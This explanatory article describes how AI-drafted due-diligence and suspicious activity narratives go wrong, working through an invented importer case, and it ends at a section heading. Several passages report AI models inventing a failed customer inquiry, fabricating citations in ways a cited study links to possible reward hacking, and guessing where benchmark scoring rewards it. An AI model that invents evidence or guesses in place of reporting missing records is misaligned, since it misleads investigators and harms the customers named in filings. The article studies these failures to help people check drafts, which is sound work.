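# Errors in AI-Drafted Due-Diligence Narratives: How They Arise, How They Are Measured and What a Person Must Check

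## What is a due-diligence narrative, and what counts as an error in one?

A due-diligence narrative is a written account of a customer and how the customer's money has moved. Banks and other financial firms keep some of these narratives on file as part of the checks they must make on the people and companies they serve, and send others to the authorities in reports of suspected financial crime. For decades, staff wrote all of them by hand. Firms now also use large language models to draft some from records that a computer system has retrieved, and a member of staff then corrects the draft.

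An AI-drafted due-diligence narrative can be fluent, well organised and wrong. It may give an amount that appears in no record, describe a phone call that nobody made, or accurately repeat a record that a later one has superseded. A check that catches one of these errors can easily miss another, so it matters what the narrative is for, which records underlie it, and which of those records the model received.

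### Due diligence and the suspicious activity report

Customer due diligence (CDD) is the set of checks that a firm makes on every customer. US bank examiners use a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of federal banking regulators. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, CDD should let a bank understand the nature and purpose of the relationship, including the types of transaction the customer is likely to make. The bank identifies the customer and, for most companies, the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control the business or own at least 25% of it). It then draws up a risk profile based on the products the customer uses, the type of customer and where it does business.

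The US rule behind these checks dates from 2016. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau in charge of it, proposed amendments on 17 November 2026. Banks already no longer have to collect ownership details again each time a company opens another account, and one amendment would write that relief into the rule, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

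Enhanced due diligence (EDD) is the deeper check that a firm makes on higher-risk customers. According to FFIEC, a bank may ask these customers for the source of their funds and wealth, financial statements, a description of their main trade area, the expected volume of transactions, and information about major customers and suppliers. The bank may also search the news for adverse reports. It repeats the check when something changes, for instance when a company gets a new owner or its account activity jumps without explanation.

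The customer's expected activity is the most important item in the profile because examiners expect a bank to use it as the baseline for spotting suspicious transactions. A $400,000 receipt isn't suspicious in itself. It stands out at a company that told its bank to expect $80,000 a month, but only if someone recorded that figure. A narrative that misstates the baseline, or how many times larger the receipt was, therefore misstates the reason for suspicion.

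When a firm suspects money laundering or another financial crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which some countries call a suspicious transaction report. Under the international standard, an institution with such a suspicion should normally identify the customer and the beneficial owner, and report to the country's financial intelligence unit (FinCEN in the United States). This rule is in *Recommendation 10*, which the Financial Action Task Force wrote for all its members; the text cited here is from CFATF, the Caribbean regional body.

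Most of a US report consists of boxes and codes, and the narrative is the only place for free text. FinCEN's guidance on writing narratives (2003) asked for who, what, when, where, why and how. The narrative should explain why the activity looked unusual for this customer and identify the accounts the money passed through, with the dates and amounts of individual transactions and not only totals. The guidance also lists things a narrative may include, among them three, discussed below, that a model can get wrong: any connection to a sanctions list, statements the customer made, and a lack of business justification or documents for the activity.

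Investigators write these narratives, usually in a bank's compliance department. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes the manual process. The investigator gathers transaction data, account details, communication logs, external alerts and the "know your customer" (KYC) profile, which holds the results of due diligence, from separate spreadsheets, case-management screens and research services. The paper cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing one report take between 25 and 315 minutes. A bank might therefore want a machine to write the first draft. *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (Law360, 2024), an article by lawyers in the field, recommends this use but leaves the decision to file with compliance staff.

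The people who read a narrative usually did not take part in the work it describes. A narrative in the firm's own file serves the colleagues who set the customer's risk rating, whoever reviews the customer next, and sometimes an examiner who tests individual decisions. A filed report goes to FinCEN's analysts, who look for trends, and to law enforcement officers, who decide whether to open or extend an investigation. Readers of a filed report see very little of what the investigator saw. In 2003 FinCEN accepted no attachments. FFIEC now describes one exception, a single spreadsheet of up to one megabyte, which suits long lists of transactions. The firm must keep everything else for five years and hand it over on request. An officer who reads that a customer refused to explain a payment therefore cannot tell from the report alone whether anyone asked the customer about it.

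Human writers make mistakes in due-diligence narratives too, and a fair account of machine drafts should start from that. To teach others how to write narratives, FinCEN published samples that it judged sufficient, and some of them contain slips. One gives a beneficiary's account number as 981012345 in one paragraph and 891012345 in the next. Another gives a range of $4,446 to $9,729 for 33 deposits, but a maximum of $9,980 for 22 of those same deposits.

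### The Harbour Tile file

A small example makes the kinds of error easier to keep apart. The customer, the people and the figures in it are invented.

Harbour Tile Ltd, a tile importer, has been a customer of a bank since March 2021. Maria Lindqvist owns 60% of the company. When the account opened, the company told the bank to expect turnover of $80,000 a month. In May 2026 the account received 14 transfers totalling $412,500 from three senders, and sent $398,000 to a company called Calder Trading.

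The full file, meaning everything the bank holds on the customer, contains three more items. The bank's screening software checked Lindqvist's name against the sanctions lists and raised an alert with the text "sanctions list match: Maria Lindqvist". An analyst later investigated the alert and cleared it as a false match in a separate note. The company also supplied invoices for ten of the 14 transfers.

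The case merits investigation because receipts were about five times the expected level, more than 96% of the money went straight out again to a single recipient, and four transfers have no invoice. A careful investigator might file a report on those facts or might first ask the company about the four transfers. Either choice could be reasonable, so the investigator needs a draft that leaves both open.

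### From a request to a draft

Suppose the investigator types, "Summarise Harbour Tile's activity in May 2026 and explain why it may be suspicious." A language model on its own has no information about Harbour Tile. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up records and adds them to the model's prompt with the request, and the model writes from them. The records in the prompt are called the retrieved context. They may be only part of the full file, but they are the model's only source on the customer.

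The lookup can work in two quite different ways. The older and more common one goes by similarity of text. The system cuts the firm's documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the request. It then scores every passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

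cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

where q stands for the request and d for the passage. A score near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction. The system takes the passages with the highest scores, say the top five, and puts them in the prompt. A sixth passage stays out, however much it matters.

The alternative is to query a graph database. Such a database stores each customer, account, transaction, address and alert as a node, and each relationship between them as a link: this person owns that company, this account received that transfer. The system turns the investigator's request into a formal query, and the database returns whatever fits. For the Harbour Tile transfers a query in Cypher, a common language for the purpose, might look like this:

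```
MATCH (c:Customer {name: "Harbour Tile Ltd"})
      -[:OWNS]->(a:Account)-[:RECEIVED]->(t:Transaction)
WHERE t.date >= date("2026-05-01") AND t.date < date("2026-06-01")
RETURN t.sender, t.amount, t.date
```

If the links are in place, this returns all 14 transfers and no others. A search by text similarity may miss some of them or return unrelated ones, because rows of dates and amounts do not resemble a question about suspicion.

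Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, built both versions for CDD and EDD and compared them. Their graph held about 10,000 synthetic customers with up to 500,000 transactions. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, could call twelve tools, including one that turned a plain-language question into a Cypher query and ran it, and another that fetched a customer's whole dossier, with accounts, related parties, sanctions hits and alerts. They instructed the model to use only what the tools returned, quote exact values and state when information was missing. For the comparison, they converted the same graph into text documents and retrieved those by similarity.

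They asked the system 200 questions at five levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, with questions such as a customer's country of residence, the graph version retrieved all of the information needed for the answer, and the text version retrieved 2.5% of it. The gap is probably this wide partly because the text version was weak. Customer numbers and account codes carry almost no meaning for a text-similarity model, and a bank could tune such a system better. The graph version's results on harder questions are more telling. On questions that needed several steps through the graph, such as finding customers with an indirect link to a sanctioned entity, it retrieved only 46% of the information needed. Its answers still scored 0.83 out of 1 for faithfulness, which measures agreement with whatever was retrieved. On questions about transactions, it retrieved 8% of the information needed.

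GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the customers were synthetic, so these figures don't measure the error rate of a bank's system in late 2026. But they show that the two quantities can differ, because a model can stick closely to its records when half of the relevant ones are missing. A better writer does not fix that, since the records are already missing when the writing starts.

The same thing happens to Harbour Tile. Say that the profile, the ownership record, the transfers and the sanctions alert all sit in the graph, while the analyst's clearance note and the invoices are scanned documents in a case folder that nobody linked to it. The system retrieves everything except the note and the invoices. The model then writes:

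> Harbour Tile Ltd, a customer since 2021, imports tiles. Its 60% owner, Maria Lindqvist, is on a sanctions list. The company's expected turnover is $80,000 a month. In May 2026 it received 14 transfers totalling $412,500. The money came from three senders, and receipts were fifty times the expected level. The company sent $398,000 to Calder Trading. When asked, it could not explain the payments.

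### Faithful is not the same as true

To check a text like this, a person or a program first breaks it into claims. A claim is one checkable statement, such as an amount, a date or a relationship. The draft makes ten claims, and a checker can compare each one with the retrieved context or the full file.

| Claim in the draft | Against the retrieved context | Against the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Customer since 2021 | Supported | True |
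| Imports tiles | Supported | True |
| Lindqvist owns 60% | Supported | True |
| Expected turnover is $80,000 a month | Supported | True |
| 14 transfers totalling $412,500 | Supported | True |
| Three senders | Supported | True |
| $398,000 sent to Calder Trading | Supported | True |
| Lindqvist is on a sanctions list | Supported by the alert | False: an analyst cleared the alert |
| The company could not explain the payments when asked | No record on the point | False: it supplied invoices for ten transfers |
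| Receipts were fifty times the expected level | Contradicted: about five times | False |

The middle column covers faithfulness, the share of a draft's claims that the retrieved context supports. The right-hand column covers factual accuracy, or whether a claim is true of the customer. Eight claims pass on faithfulness and seven on accuracy, and the sentence about sanctions accounts for the entire difference.

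Writers on language models do not always separate agreement with the source from factual accuracy. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris) defines faithfulness as agreement with "the ground truth or source material", which covers both. The definition is broad because the review spans several tasks. It notes that a summary can be checked against its source alone, whereas an open question needs a known correct answer. A due-diligence narrative is both a summary of records and an answer to a question about a real person, and the facts about that person do not depend on which records the system found. The narrower meaning of faithfulness, agreement with the source alone, is more useful here because it treats records the system failed to retrieve as a separate problem.

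In this setting, a "hallucination" is a claim that the records given to the model do not support, either because they contradict it or because they contain nothing on the point. The Harbour Tile draft has two hallucinations, the fifty-fold multiple and the failed explanation. The sentence about sanctions is false and probably the most damaging in the draft, but it is not a hallucination under this definition.

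A claim can also be true but unfaithful to the prompt. If the model had written that Harbour Tile supplied invoices for ten transfers, the claim would have been true, but the model would have been guessing, because the prompt contained no invoice. A firm cannot rely on a lucky guess when an investigator later asks for the supporting document.

Even the full file can be wrong, because some customers lie about what they do and a registered owner may be a front for somebody else. Experienced writers guard against this by attributing claims to their source. In one of FinCEN's model narratives, the customer "claimed he was the self-employed owner of a grocery store". That sentence is true even if someone else owns the store. If the draft drops "claimed", it states his ownership as fact, which the file may not support.

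### Five kinds of error

Errors in due-diligence narratives fall into five kinds. Malin and colleagues mention two ways a model introduces a false statement. It attaches a real fact to the wrong thing or, more commonly, makes a fact up. Narratives need finer categories because the remedy depends on where the evidence against a claim lies.

Some claims contradict the records the model had. One example is "fifty times the expected level". The expected level was $80,000 a month, and the account received $412,500, which is 5.2 times that amount. Wrong dates, transposed digits and a payment with sender and recipient reversed are errors of the same kind. In principle these are the easiest errors to catch, because the evidence is already in the prompt. In this case the figures are also in the draft, so a reviewer could find the mistake without opening the file. But "fifty times" is the sort of phrase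 a hurried reader remembers.

Other claims are invented, with nothing in the records on the point. The Harbour Tile draft states that the company could not explain the payments when asked, but the retrieved context contains no record of a question or an answer. Naik and colleagues found the same kind of error when they gave case data directly to models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. On complex cases, the drafts contained made-up interactions and transactions, even though the instructions forbade any additions. The researchers did not publish a count, so their test shows that this happens but not how often.

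An invented exchange with the customer fits easily into a due-diligence narrative. One of FinCEN's sample narratives concerns two shell-like companies whose bank could find no business reason for their transfers. The bank had searched public records and commercial databases and had called both companies, but the numbers were disconnected. The narrative recounts these attempts, which are a good part of what makes it persuasive. An AI model that has learned how such reports sound can describe a failed inquiry that nobody made, and the officer reading the report would give it the same weight as a real one.

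The sanctions claim is a third kind of error, faithful to the retrieved context but false given the full file. The alert in the prompt reads "match", and the draft repeats it. A reviewer who checked only the records the model had used would approve the sentence. To find the error, the reviewer would have to suspect that a clearance note exists and then open it. Such an error would also be prominent, because FinCEN suggests mentioning any link to a sanctions list in a narrative's opening paragraph.

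How to classify that sentence depends on the alert's wording. Screening software compares names, and many people share a name, so an alert is only a reason to look further. If the record had read "possible match, awaiting review", the error in "is on a sanctions list" would have been an inference stated as fact.

The last kind of error is stating an inference as fact when the records support only a suspicion. The Harbour Tile draft has no clear case of this, but it would have if it had added, "The company is laundering money on behalf of Calder Trading." The transfers show that money arrived and left within a month, but not why. A narrative has to include some inference, because explaining what is suspicious goes beyond listing transactions. The good samples make clear what is inferred or unknown. One is about a used-car dealer who deposited $9,800 in cash six times in ten days, just under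 the $10,000 at which a bank must report cash. The deposits "appear" to be structured to avoid that report, and the source of the cash and what happened to the money after it left the bank are both given as "unknown". Without those words, each of these statements would be an error, even with every figure correct.

It is sometimes hard to tell an inference from an invention, so it is safer to classify a claim by its content than by a guess about how the model arrived at it. For example, the model may have based its statement that Harbour Tile could not explain its payments on the lack of invoices in the context. But the statement means that someone asked the customer for an explanation and the customer could not give one, and there is no record of that exchange.

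The last kind is omission: the draft leaves out a material fact that is in the full file. Harbour Tile's invoices are the example. They cover ten of the 14 transfers, and with them the story changes from a tile importer with a flood of unexplained money to one with a busy month and four payments still to account for. "Material" is a matter of judgement. Nobody needs the company's fax number, and a narrative that included everything would be useless to its reader. But a fact that would change how an investigator reads the rest is material on any view, including a fact that speaks for the customer. (The missing clearance note does not need a second entry under this heading, since its absence already shows up as the false claim about sanctions.)

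Human-written narratives have long suffered from omissions. FinCEN's samples of insufficient narratives include a three-line version of the grocery-store case, in which a man sends nine wires totalling $225,000 to "a Dubai based company". The lines contain no errors of fact, but they are close to worthless to an investigator because they omit the dates, the recipient's name and bank, and the customer's relationship with the bank. According to Law360, regulators who examine reports still fault firms for leaving out related or connected parties.

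It is also the hardest error to find by checking a draft sentence by sentence, because there is no sentence to check. In the Harbour Tile draft, a reviewer might happen to find the invoices while checking the correspondence for the claim that the company could not explain its payments. If that claim were deleted, the draft would be more accurate, but nothing in it would lead a reviewer to the invoices.

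## Why does a model misstate a customer's records when it has been given them?

An error can enter a draft when the system looks up records, when ordinary software arranges them into a prompt, or when the language model writes the text. The four faults in the Harbour Tile draft are the sanctions claim, the missing invoices, the company's supposed failure to explain its payments, and the fifty-fold multiple. The multiple is the only one for which the model had every record it needed.

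In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti scored the retrieval of records separately from the finished answers. They attribute hallucinations mainly to the writing stage and say that retrieval errors make them worse. That ranking depends partly on how hallucination is defined. An answer that faithfully repeats a wrong record does not count as a hallucination, so the ranking understates how much retrieval contributes to errors.

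### Missing, mixed and outdated records

The simplest failure is a search that misses a record. A text-similarity search gives the model only the top-ranked passages, so a needed passage that ranks too low never reaches the model. Mala and colleagues tested five search methods on questions about Wikipedia, each of which needed two paragraphs to answer. BM25, an older method that matches exact words, ranked the needed paragraphs higher than any of the three methods that compare meanings. It scored 0.36, against 0.29 for the best of the three, on a scale where 1 means the needed paragraphs come first. Customer records are full of names and account numbers, so matching exact words may matter even more there.

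A graph query fails differently, because one missing link removes a record from the results completely. Harbour Tile's unlinked case folder explains both the sanctions claim and the omission of the invoices. The model could not detect the missing link, because a query returns the same empty result whether it fails to find a clearance note or the customer has none.

The lookup can also merge two customers. Suppose the bank has a second customer called Maria Lindqvist, who runs a restaurant. Before the records go into a graph, software has to decide which of them concern the same person. If it matches records by name, it creates one Lindqvist with a tile company, a restaurant and both sets of transactions. A text search can mix up the two customers later, when it retrieves passages. A passage that reads "Ms Lindqvist sent $60,000 abroad" may have lost its customer number when the system split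 the document, but the search can still retrieve it because it resembles a question about Lindqvist's payments. The model then writes a coherent account that treats two people as one, and every sentence agrees with the prompt.

An outdated record is retrieved because similarity scores don't reflect dates. A customer profile from 2021 and its 2025 update use nearly the same words, so they get nearly the same vector, and the old one may rank first. If both versions arrive without their dates, the model cannot tell which is current. The sanctions alert was also outdated, since the analyst's note had superseded it.

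Many systems cut documents into passages of a set length, which can separate the rows of a long table from their column headings. For example, one passage might end with "Received ($ thousand)" and "Sent ($ thousand)", and the next might begin with "May 2026, 412.5, 398.0". The second passage alone doesn't show which figure was received and which was sent, or whether 412.5 means $412.50 or $412,500. A model given only that passage has to guess, and may get the direction or the amount wrong.

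### A false sentence from a template

Some errors arise in the software between the records and the text. Abolfadl (2026) describes one in unusual detail in *KONTOGRAPH*, which presents an experimental system of the same name. The system screens instant euro payments for money laundering and must decide on each within 200 milliseconds. Abolfadl built and tested it on about 1.56 million simulated payments. For the payments it flags, the system drafts fragments of a SAR narrative in two languages.

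Each fragment starts from a counterfactual, a statement of what would have to be different for the alert to disappear. Abolfadl preferred counterfactuals to the more usual lists of influential factors because an investigator can check them against the account. The system produces two kinds. One identifies particular payments whose removal would bring the risk score below the threshold. The other identifies an aggregate indicator, such as the number of payments an account received in a day, but no particular payments.

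The software used the same template for both kinds of counterfactual, filling it with a list of payments and a count of them. For a counterfactual about an indicator, the list was empty, so the software printed "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by a colon and nothing else. Abolfadl points out that this sentence cited transactional evidence that did not exist, in text meant for a regulatory filing.

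Abolfadl fixed this by making the generator check the kind of counterfactual before choosing the wording. For the second kind, the generator now writes that the counterfactual "is a statement about an aggregate indicator, not about any identified transaction", and that the indicator does not by itself identify conduct to report.

The paper does not describe a language model in this step. The count of zero and the counterfactual were both correct. The mistake came from a programmer's assumption that every explanation comes with payments attached, so a better model would not have prevented it. A system that does use a language model can contain the same fault one step earlier, in the prompt. If a fixed line such as "The following payments support the alert:" is followed by an empty list, the prompt falsely implies that such payments exist. A model asked to turn that line into smooth prose might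 write that the alert "rests on related payments", and a reader would no longer see the literal "0" that could have revealed the mistake.

One case from one simulated system cannot establish Abolfadl's claim that this kind of failure is "characteristic rather than incidental" for automated reporting, but the same project revealed other faults that would put false facts into a narrative. In one, a database command counted a blank row as a payment, so every account's first payment appeared to follow an earlier one. In another, the software used the same key for an account as payer and as payee, so a request for the account's outgoing history returned its incoming history. For Harbour Tile, this mix-up could cause money received to be reported as money sent.

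These figures went into the detection model, not the narrative. Code review had missed both faults, but automated tests found them. Some tests compared two versions of the same calculation, and others altered later payments and checked that no earlier figure changed. A language model given such figures would have repeated them, and checking its narrative against the prompt would not have revealed the errors.

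### Wrong column, wrong scale, wrong sum

Even when the lookup and the software have both worked and the right table is in the prompt, the model still has to pick the right row and column. If it is off by one column, it reports a real figure for the wrong period, which is hard to spot because the amount does appear in the records. Totals and multiples often appear in no record, so the model also has to calculate them.

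In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models get such figures wrong. They took the annual reports that large US companies file with the securities regulator, found sentences containing a figure that the report's tables could supply, and blanked out the figure. The model received the tables, the text introducing them, and the sentences before and after the gap. It had to reason step by step and restore the figure. The scoring allowed for rounding and different ways of writing the same amount, so "$1,230 million" matched "USD 1.23 billion".

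The researchers built two sets of questions. For the smaller set, financial experts reviewed 1,124 figures from nine companies, judged that 300 could be worked out from the tables and text, and sorted those 300 by the reasoning each required. The table below shows the share that four of the 16 models each restored correctly.

| What the figure required | Items | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
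|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one cell | 212 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 66.0% |
| Comparing one measure across periods or categories | 58 | 91.4% | 93.1% | 87.9% | 36.2% |
| Combining two measures | 22 | 95.5% | 81.8% | 72.7% | 31.8% |
| Three or more measures, or several steps | 8 | 75.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |

The three stronger models got even the simplest task, copying one number from a table, wrong 3% to 6% of the time. A narrative may contain thirty figures. If each figure had an independent 4% chance of being wrong, about 70% of such narratives would contain at least one error.

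The larger set covered 453 companies and 2,406 figures. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. These scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers kept a figure only if all three models had classified it as answerable. Other features of the test may lower the scores. Gemini's numbers were right 97.8% of the time and its units 93.1%, so some of its errors may be as minor as a missing currency sign.

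Zhang and colleagues stress that even the best models fail on 10% to 20% of the most complex calculations. That range rests on ten items in the larger set, of which Gemini missed one and Claude two. On the eight comparable items in the smaller set, Gemini missed two and Claude five. These samples are too small to establish a failure rate. There is better evidence that accuracy declines from simple lookups to harder calculations, since the decline appears in all four columns of the table, with one exception for Gemini. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so a bank should not assume that a model from late 2026 makes mistakes at the same rate.

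Models may keep making the same kinds of mistake even if their error rates change. A recurring one was an error of scale, in which a model found the right number but left out the magnitude, writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting only these errors would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the larger set from 37.0% to 57.7%.

In another example, two models did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong inputs. A property fund had bought a 90% interest in a venture, and the venture had bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. The models had to fill in a blank for what the fund paid for its interest. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, which left out the mortgage. A table gave an 18.1% share of the debt as $7.2 million, which implies a total debt of about $39.7 million. Subtracting that from the price leaves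 $22.4 million, and 90% of that is $20.2 million, the correct answer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, of the models tested, got it right. A reviewer who only rechecked the arithmetic in the wrong answer would not have caught the error.

The "fifty times" in the Harbour Tile draft could have come about in either way. The receipts were 5.16 times the expected $80,000. The model would have got 51.6 if it had dropped a zero from the $80,000 or misplaced the decimal point in the multiple. The finished sentence doesn't include the working, so a reader can't tell which happened.

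Better retrieval does not help here, because the right numbers are already in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three over ten trials. The model processes text in chunks that can be several letters long, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out and reliably counted one. Models also process long numbers in chunks, which may contribute to errors in digits and scale, though neither the letter test nor FAITH isolates that cause.

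### When learned knowledge competes with the record

A language model chooses each word using both the prompt and the patterns it learned in training, and the two can conflict. Harbour Tile is a small private company, so the model will have learned little or nothing about it in training that could conflict with the file. The risk is greater for subjects that many documents describe, such as well-known companies, countries and rules. A model trained mostly on older text might still fault a US bank for not collecting ownership details again when a company opened a second account, even if the prompt included the bank's current policy.

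A similar problem arises when a customer shares a name with a public figure. If the records describe a dentist but the model learned a great deal about a minister of the same name during training, it may add the minister's details to the dentist's narrative. This merges two people, as in the lookup, but no search log would show the minister's details because they came from training.

Mala and colleagues say that RAG systems particularly struggle when retrieved text conflicts with the model's learned knowledge. They also warn that forcing a model to follow its context strictly is risky, because it suppresses knowledge the model needs to interpret that context. They draw both points from other researchers' work and did not test them. Neither point comes with an error rate for customer records.

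The evidence on long inputs is similarly thin. An EDD file can run to hundreds of pages, and a record in the prompt can have little effect on the draft. Mala and colleagues cite research in which models often ignored evidence in the middle of a long input, but it dates from 2024, which is old for this field. The FAITH inputs were fairly demanding, averaging about 19 tables each, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of tables to see whether errors increased. A bank that puts a whole file into the prompt to avoid retrieval errors therefore can't assume that the model will use all of it.

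### Filling a gap

The remaining error is the sentence "When asked, it could not explain the payments", which had no basis in the prompt. The investigator had asked why the activity might be suspicious, the prompt included no invoice, and reports of suspicious activity often describe a customer with no good explanation, so the sentence was a likely continuation. The model could have written "The records contain no explanation for these payments", which would have accurately described what it had been given. Why did it produce the riskier sentence instead?

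Kalai and colleagues explain these errors in two parts, one for each main stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text with the same statistical patterns as an enormous collection of documents. They show that a well-fitted model will produce some falsehoods even if every document in the collection is correct.

The proof links writing to an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half of the statements come from the (correct) training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It classifies a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong, then

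err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their true total probability. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. Each error that the model wrongly classifies as valid therefore appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with a probability of at least 1/|E|, which is twice as much. The other kind of test mistake is a valid statement that falls below the cut-off. The model gives such statements too little probability, and apart from the two correction terms, the missing probability has to go to errors.

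The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nothing else about a person helps a model work out their birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% wrong. Models seldom make errors with spelling or capital cities, because spelling follows patterns and capital cities appear constantly in the training data.

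What a tile importer told its bank in May 2026 is like a person's birthday, in that a model cannot work it out from general knowledge. The model can copy the answer if it is in the prompt. Applying the theory to customer records is an inference, and the theory gives no error rate for a bank.

Theories like this also differ in what they count as false. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds. In that framework, a fact is anything that belongs to the distribution of training documents, with no separate notion of truth. A sentence about a customer who could not explain some payments might therefore count as a fact merely because such documents contain it. The 2025 paper instead divides the possible responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors, but it leaves out cases that depend on context outside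 the prompt and response. The clearance note for Lindqvist is roughly that sort of context, so the theory is more useful for understanding the invented explanation than the sanctions claim.

### Why later training may not remove the guess

Pretraining does not make guessing inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Developers also train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements.

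Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student facing an exam marked this way should never leave a blank. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, and a blank scores zero. Now suppose that each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

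which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 30% sure of a claim gains 0.3 points on average by guessing under the usual marking, and loses 6 under the stricter one. For a statement that a customer failed to explain some payments, the stricter marking is closer to what a bank would want.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit at most. Retrieval doesn't change this incentive to guess, because the same scoring rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

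*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to four other prominent benchmarks but finds it stronger for some formats than others. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average, so guessing is always better than leaving the answer blank. In open writing, a random string of words earns nothing, and guessing helps only if the model has some indication of the answer. A due-diligence narrative is open writing, but the form of a typical report gives the model many clues about what would sound right, which may be enough to earn credit from a grader who does not check the file.

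*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the 2025 paper, reports an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 short factual questions. As a precaution, the researchers then had each model answer twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. All four models gave fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone, meaning the share of questions answered correctly, would reject the precaution.

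When the question included the marking scheme, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points per error, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

This shows that the usual marking favours guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models came from it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge in the 2026 paper that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. The rates fell while most leading tests still rewarded guesses, so developers can evidently reduce hallucinations despite that incentive.

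*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a more direct test, which held each model fixed and changed what the user asked for. It used 900 questions about US court cases, science and medicine. The models were open and of moderate size. Some were only pretrained, and others had further training to follow instructions and please users. The further-trained models invented far more citations overall (56.7% against 4.8%). Asking for citations sharply raised the invention rate in these models but not in the pretrained ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

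Naboulsi asked whether training had rewarded the models for looking well sourced, and concluded "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that invented citations would increase most where the temptation to invent them was greatest, but they did not. The models may instead have been following the instruction to supply citations. Either explanation is a concern for due-diligence drafts, because the instruction "Explain why it may be suspicious" also asks for something that the records may not contain, and a model trained to be helpful may supply it anyway. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for narratives as for citations.

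Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten small open models and found that a model can invent information even when something in it registers that the information is missing. They looked at the moment just before the first word of an answer, when the model has a score for every possible next word. They subtracted the highest score among words that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", from the highest score among words that begin an answer. A positive result means that the model leans towards answering.

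The researchers made some of their questions unanswerable by removing a document needed for the answer, much as Harbour Tile's invoices were missing. The score was usually lower for these questions, so the models carried information about the gap. But it was still positive for 27% of them on average, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Earlier parts of the network pushed towards an answer, and later parts pushed against it, often too weakly. These models are much smaller than the ones a bank would probably use, and the larger models in each family generally did better.

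Retrieval can make a model more likely to answer when it should abstain. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models abstained less often when they were given retrieved documents, and that all the models tested often gave a false answer when those documents were insufficient. Those models are now old. The Harbour Tile prompt would have created the same risk, because it contained plenty of records and nothing in it indicated that a folder of invoices was missing.

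## How is faithfulness scored, and what does the score miss?

A faithfulness score estimates how much of a draft is supported by its records, without a person reading either. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's output) checks each claim in the draft against the retrieved context, and a program calculates the share that passed. The best-known version comes from Ragas (Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment), a free software package. Es, James and colleagues (2023, *Ragas*) designed it for cases with no correct answer to compare against.

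Faithfulness can be scored without a correct narrative to compare the draft against. This suits due diligence, because a bank has no correct narrative about a customer until somebody writes one. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software, points out in its guide *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* that this also lets a firm score every draft as the system produces it, not only drafts from a prepared test.

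### Split, check and divide

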